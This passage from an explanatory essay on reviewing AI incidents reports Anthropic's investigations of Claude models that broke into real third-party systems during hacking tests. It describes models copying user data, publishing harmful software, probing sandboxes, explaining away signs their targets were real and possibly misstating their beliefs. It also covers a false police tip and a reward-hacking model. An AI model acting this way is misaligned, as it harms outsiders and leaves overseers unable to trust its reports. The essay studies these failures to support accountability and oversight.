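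The logging duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. It didn't postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

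It is unclear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation under Article 86. That article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already names the relevant uses.

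Another amended provision concerns high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules begin to apply. The Act covers their operators only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this limit also applies to Article 86, so a bank that never significantly redesigned its system might not owe an explanation under the Act even after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

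Until a court settles this, Marta would do better to ask for an explanation under the GDPR. The bank could object that Lang, not the system, made the decision. But the Austrian operator had also relied on an automated score, so Marta would have a reasonable case if Lang had simply followed the system's score.

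## Reviewing an incident step by step

If the bank had not kept Marta's statements and the version of the system that read them, Petra Lang could not have told her that relabelling one transfer changed her score. A letter like Lang's comes at the end of a review. The order of the earlier steps matters because some of them destroy evidence that others need.

### The order of a review

For the coding agent that deleted a customer's backups, the steps would be:

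1. Preserve the records. Stop the agent, then copy its transcript, instructions, stored memory and permissions, and note the exact model version, before anyone repairs anything.
2. Identify what acted: which instance sent the command, and whether other agents took part.
3. Establish the facts from sources the model didn't write, such as the hosting company's logs.
4. Test rival explanations by rerunning the agent with one thing changed at a time.
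5. Trace the human decisions, including who granted the permissions and who dismissed a warning.
6. Report to the people affected and to any regulator, correct what went wrong, and check that the correction worked.

If the deployer starts by rewriting the agent's instructions, as companies are often tempted to do, and keeps no copy of the originals, nobody can find out later how often the original agent would have deleted the backups. Starting by asking the agent what happened, which is also tempting, lets its answer influence what people look for in the logs.

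Part of the last step can't wait, though. If an agent has stolen a company's passwords, the company needs to change them immediately, so it should get a short warning as soon as the basic facts are clear.

Attributability matters most in the fourth step. If reruns show that the deletion expresses a disposition of this model version, every other customer using it is at risk. Answerability helps because the model's stated reasons suggest explanations to test, and reviewers can ask the people involved why they thought the permissions were safe. Accountability should come after the fifth step, because a reviewer who starts by looking for someone to blame may stop at the first person who looks guilty.

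### Reviews without blame

Aviation separates finding causes from finding fault. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators don't assign blame or liability. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. NASA runs a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

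The engineer who let the coding agent delete files knows things that no log contains, such as what she thought the permission covered. If she could lose her job for admitting this, she has a reason to keep quiet, and the company may give its next agent the same permission.

Aviation hasn't abolished blame. People might take less care if nobody were ever held accountable, and victims may reasonably want more than a list of lessons. Families can still sue an airline, and prosecutors can charge a pilot who flew drunk. EU aviation law protects staff who report honest mistakes, but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations, an approach specialists call "just culture".

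A review without blame mainly protects individuals who speak openly, and it doesn't release companies from what they owe. An AI company has good reason to promise its engineers such a review, but it can't expect the people it harms to promise not to blame it. Airlines don't run the official investigations into their own crashes, but AI has no equivalent of an independent accident board with legal powers, so the developer's own review is often the only detailed account the public gets.

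### Four incidents during tests

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had reached real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open.

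| Model | What it did | How it described its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied users' data | Real, but included in the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
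| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped |

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three of the incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except one that it still hadn't reached when it published the report on 30 July.

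That first search missed some transcripts, which contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic found them in August, before the outside review began, while gathering material for the reviewer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

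### Why the July report blamed the test

The July report called its three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models don't act as their developers intended. The models had been told that they were offline and instructed to attack something, and the prompts set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. None of the models broke out of a sealed environment, and none seemed to pursue any goal except the assigned one. The newest model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic.

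The report criticised Mythos 5 for the lengths it went to, whatever it believed. But it also stated as fact that the model believed it was in a simulation, when the evidence was mostly that the model had written so in its reasoning. The claim spread quickly, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* repeated it.

By 31 August, Anthropic had described both a security failure and two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September assessment withdrew the strong claims about belief. Anthropic wrote that it should not have based those claims solely on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

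Publishing early was still the right decision because the affected organisations needed to know. But Anthropic could just as quickly have reported that Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, which was true, and left open whether the model believed this.

### What Mythos 5 believed

A harmful act doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations. It calls this kind of investigation model forensics.

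Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake because its prompt misled it. It might have read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It might not have cared whether its targets were real, or it might have known that they were and written that they weren't.

To test the first explanation, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. These instances judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap must come from the method, since the separate instances were asked directly and hadn't spent hours in an exercise that began with a false statement. But the gap is so large that an honest mistake is hard to accept as the whole explanation.

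Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model said they might in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, this had dropped to about 15%, although the evidence that the systems were real kept growing. The model admitted harm more often in a private note, with the rate rising from 13% to 27%. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

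These answers contradict one another, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. They don't reveal which ones were.

### Resampling the decision

Resampling, or rerunning the model from partway through the transcript with edited evidence, doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the harmful software by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

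The model stopped when it was certain of harming real people, which counts against complete indifference. But a strong possibility of harming them didn't stop it, and knowingly taking a serious risk is close to what lawyers mean by recklessness.

The model's own recent turns also seemed to make it more likely to continue. In some reruns, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. An instruction at the start of a long task may therefore have little influence hours later.

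Resampling has limits. The edited evidence may look artificial, and each rerun begins with a transcript full of the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. These problems affect every condition, so comparisons between conditions are more convincing than any single percentage.

Opus 4.7, one of the other two models Anthropic studied in depth, had a different fault. It respected a refusal but hardly ever checked whether it had permission. It said that its target was a real company in 89% of answers and that it had permission to enter in 75%, but when asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had. More evidence that the company was real did not change its conduct. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit note from the operator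 reduced the share to zero.

The internal research model shows the risk of judging a model's character from one transcript. The July report credited the model for deciding to stop, but when Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would still have about a one in three chance of continuing after 200 actions (0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.32). If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

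### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated (19%), the description indicated that the surroundings were real. A second tool compares internal activity with the activity that usually precedes a particular word. Patterns linked to words such as "perhaps" appeared slightly more often when Mythos 5 was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions in the text) than in similar text (8.2%).

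The first tool can produce false details, and the difference found with the second is small. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own, though they weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. There is therefore good evidence of biased reasoning and recklessness, while deliberate lying is possible but unproven.

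### Whether other models would do the same

To find out how general the problem was, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight models on them. In one scenario, the only solution to a hacking exercise was outside its stated scope. The table shows how often each model did something Anthropic classed as severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The last column covers ordinary coding and data tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox (a closed test environment).

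| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise, and the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to mean anything. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in every replication, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 left the sandbox more often.

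In a third scenario, based loosely on the Hugging Face incident, none of these models carried out the attack. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This supports the suspicion that rewarding cheating during training makes such attacks more likely.

These rates don't predict what the models would do in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way, and in these runs it was right. A model that harms only simulated people is less worrying, unless it tends to mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

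### A misconfigured test and a reckless model

The July and September reports can both be correct, even though one faults the test and the other faults the model. Either a sealed test or a model that stopped when it suspected its targets were real would have prevented the harm.

A separate incident helps to show that the connection left open by accident wasn't the whole problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into someone else's software and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept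 it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Yet the connection wasn't the only fault in the tests in Anthropic's incidents. The Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it couldn't finish and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to stop without penalty, that model abandoned the task every time, within four turns of the point where its target had gone down.

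Each finding calls for its own correction, and for a test of whether the correction worked.

| Finding | Correction | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The test had an open connection | Seal it, and monitor runs as they happen | Try to reach the internet before every evaluation |
| The prompt claimed there was no internet but set no limits | State which systems are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions | See whether models stay in scope when the internet is within reach of a simulated test |
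| The task was impossible and the model couldn't quit | Confirm that the task is solvable, and provide a way to stop | Break the target on purpose and see whether the model can stop |
| The model explained away signs of danger | Train it on impossible tasks that reward only stopping | Test it on kinds of task that weren't in the training |

Both the test and the model need correcting. Even with the test fixed, the same model would still run on badly configured systems at customers' companies. The next version would also have faults nobody has found yet, and if the test weren't fixed, a single configuration error could give that version internet access.

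### The people behind both failures

The finding about the model also involves decisions people made. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of a few training tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. In Anthropic's tests at the time, the version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment, but within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

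Anthropic now thinks removing those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct. In a later experiment, the company trained a version of Mythos 5 on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Whether the people who made that decision deserve blame depends on what they could have known. They had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy and little evidence that the tasks helped, so the choice may have been reasonable at the time. They also stood to gain from a more usable product, which is a reason to examine closely how they weighed that small decline. Anthropic says it will no longer accept such compromises as it trains more powerful models.

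The open connection is harder to trace. The July report attributes it to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and Irregular told Axios only that its own investigation was continuing. Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a culture of blameless reviews, it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is considerate towards its partner and probably helped Anthropic act quickly, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which company was supposed to check the connection. A review can name that company and still protect individual engineers.

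### When a developer reviews itself

Anthropic sells the models it was investigating. It chose the questions, held the evidence and decided which transcripts to publish. Claude also did much of the reading and grading, and Anthropic acknowledges that people couldn't check all of that work by hand.

Anthropic's September assessment is still stronger evidence than most self-reviews. It reached harsher conclusions than the July report, described a training decision as a mistake and came with the full Mythos 5 transcript, which others can analyse. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected two errors, one of which had made the internal model's break-in sound worse than it was. But readers can judge only the published evidence, so someone outside the company has to review the rest.

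METR has proposed questions that such an outside investigation should answer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists some of them, including whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. To answer them, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

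Anthropic's agreement with METR provides much of this. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's list of updates up to 5 November 2026 included no report on these incidents. That is only weak evidence that none existed, because the list also leaves out METR's published report on the Hugging Face incident.

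That earlier report shows what outside access can look like. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page objected that the agents' activity had started earlier and continued later, and that the investigators could not address whether it was part of a broader pattern. If the company sets the scope of an investigation, investigators can report honestly on everything they examined and still miss the main problem.

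Companies can also control what outside reviewers publish. Anthropic had the right to veto all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help competitors. That may well be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence it can't see. METR was at least free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

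AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident on the same day. Neither was neutral, since AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model. But they had different things to be embarrassed about, so each could notice what the other might prefer to leave out.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A review can't begin until somebody notices the incident. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done little damage, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. According to Fortune's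 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The complaint is fair, because the police had no good way to find out on their own. A false tip from a model looks like one from a person. Similarly, the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report hadn't noticed the break-ins. When victims can't detect an incident, the developer has to look for it.

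Detection was also the slowest step in handling the four hacking incidents. The earliest of the three in the July report dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it, and the Opus 4.6 incident went unnoticed for about seven months. After identifying the first three, Anthropic took three days to start notifying the organisations and six to tell the public.

### Reporting deadlines

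The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, both require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Who receives the report | A national regulator for high-risk systems; the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
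| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware, for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for general-purpose models | 15 days after discovery |
| Shorter deadlines | For high-risk systems, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU law and SB 53 both set 15-day deadlines, but they cover different incidents. The EU's definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

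Under these definitions, California law probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of the four hacking incidents, since nobody is known to have been hurt. EU law is less clear. Copying people's personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights if those people were in the EU, but Anthropic hasn't named the organisations. The deadlines for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to a general-purpose model in a hacking test, even once the postponed rules take effect. Neither law seems to cover the false tip.

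For high-risk systems, the AI Act also protects the first step of a review. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that retrained a model to stop the problem before reporting it could break this rule. Suspending the system and keeping a copy would stop the harm and preserve the evidence.

Neither law would have shortened the delay in Philadelphia much, even if it had covered the tip. Both 15-day periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that rarely checks its transcripts can meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened. A duty to search the logs of agents with internet access, say once a week, would have helped the police more than a shorter deadline.
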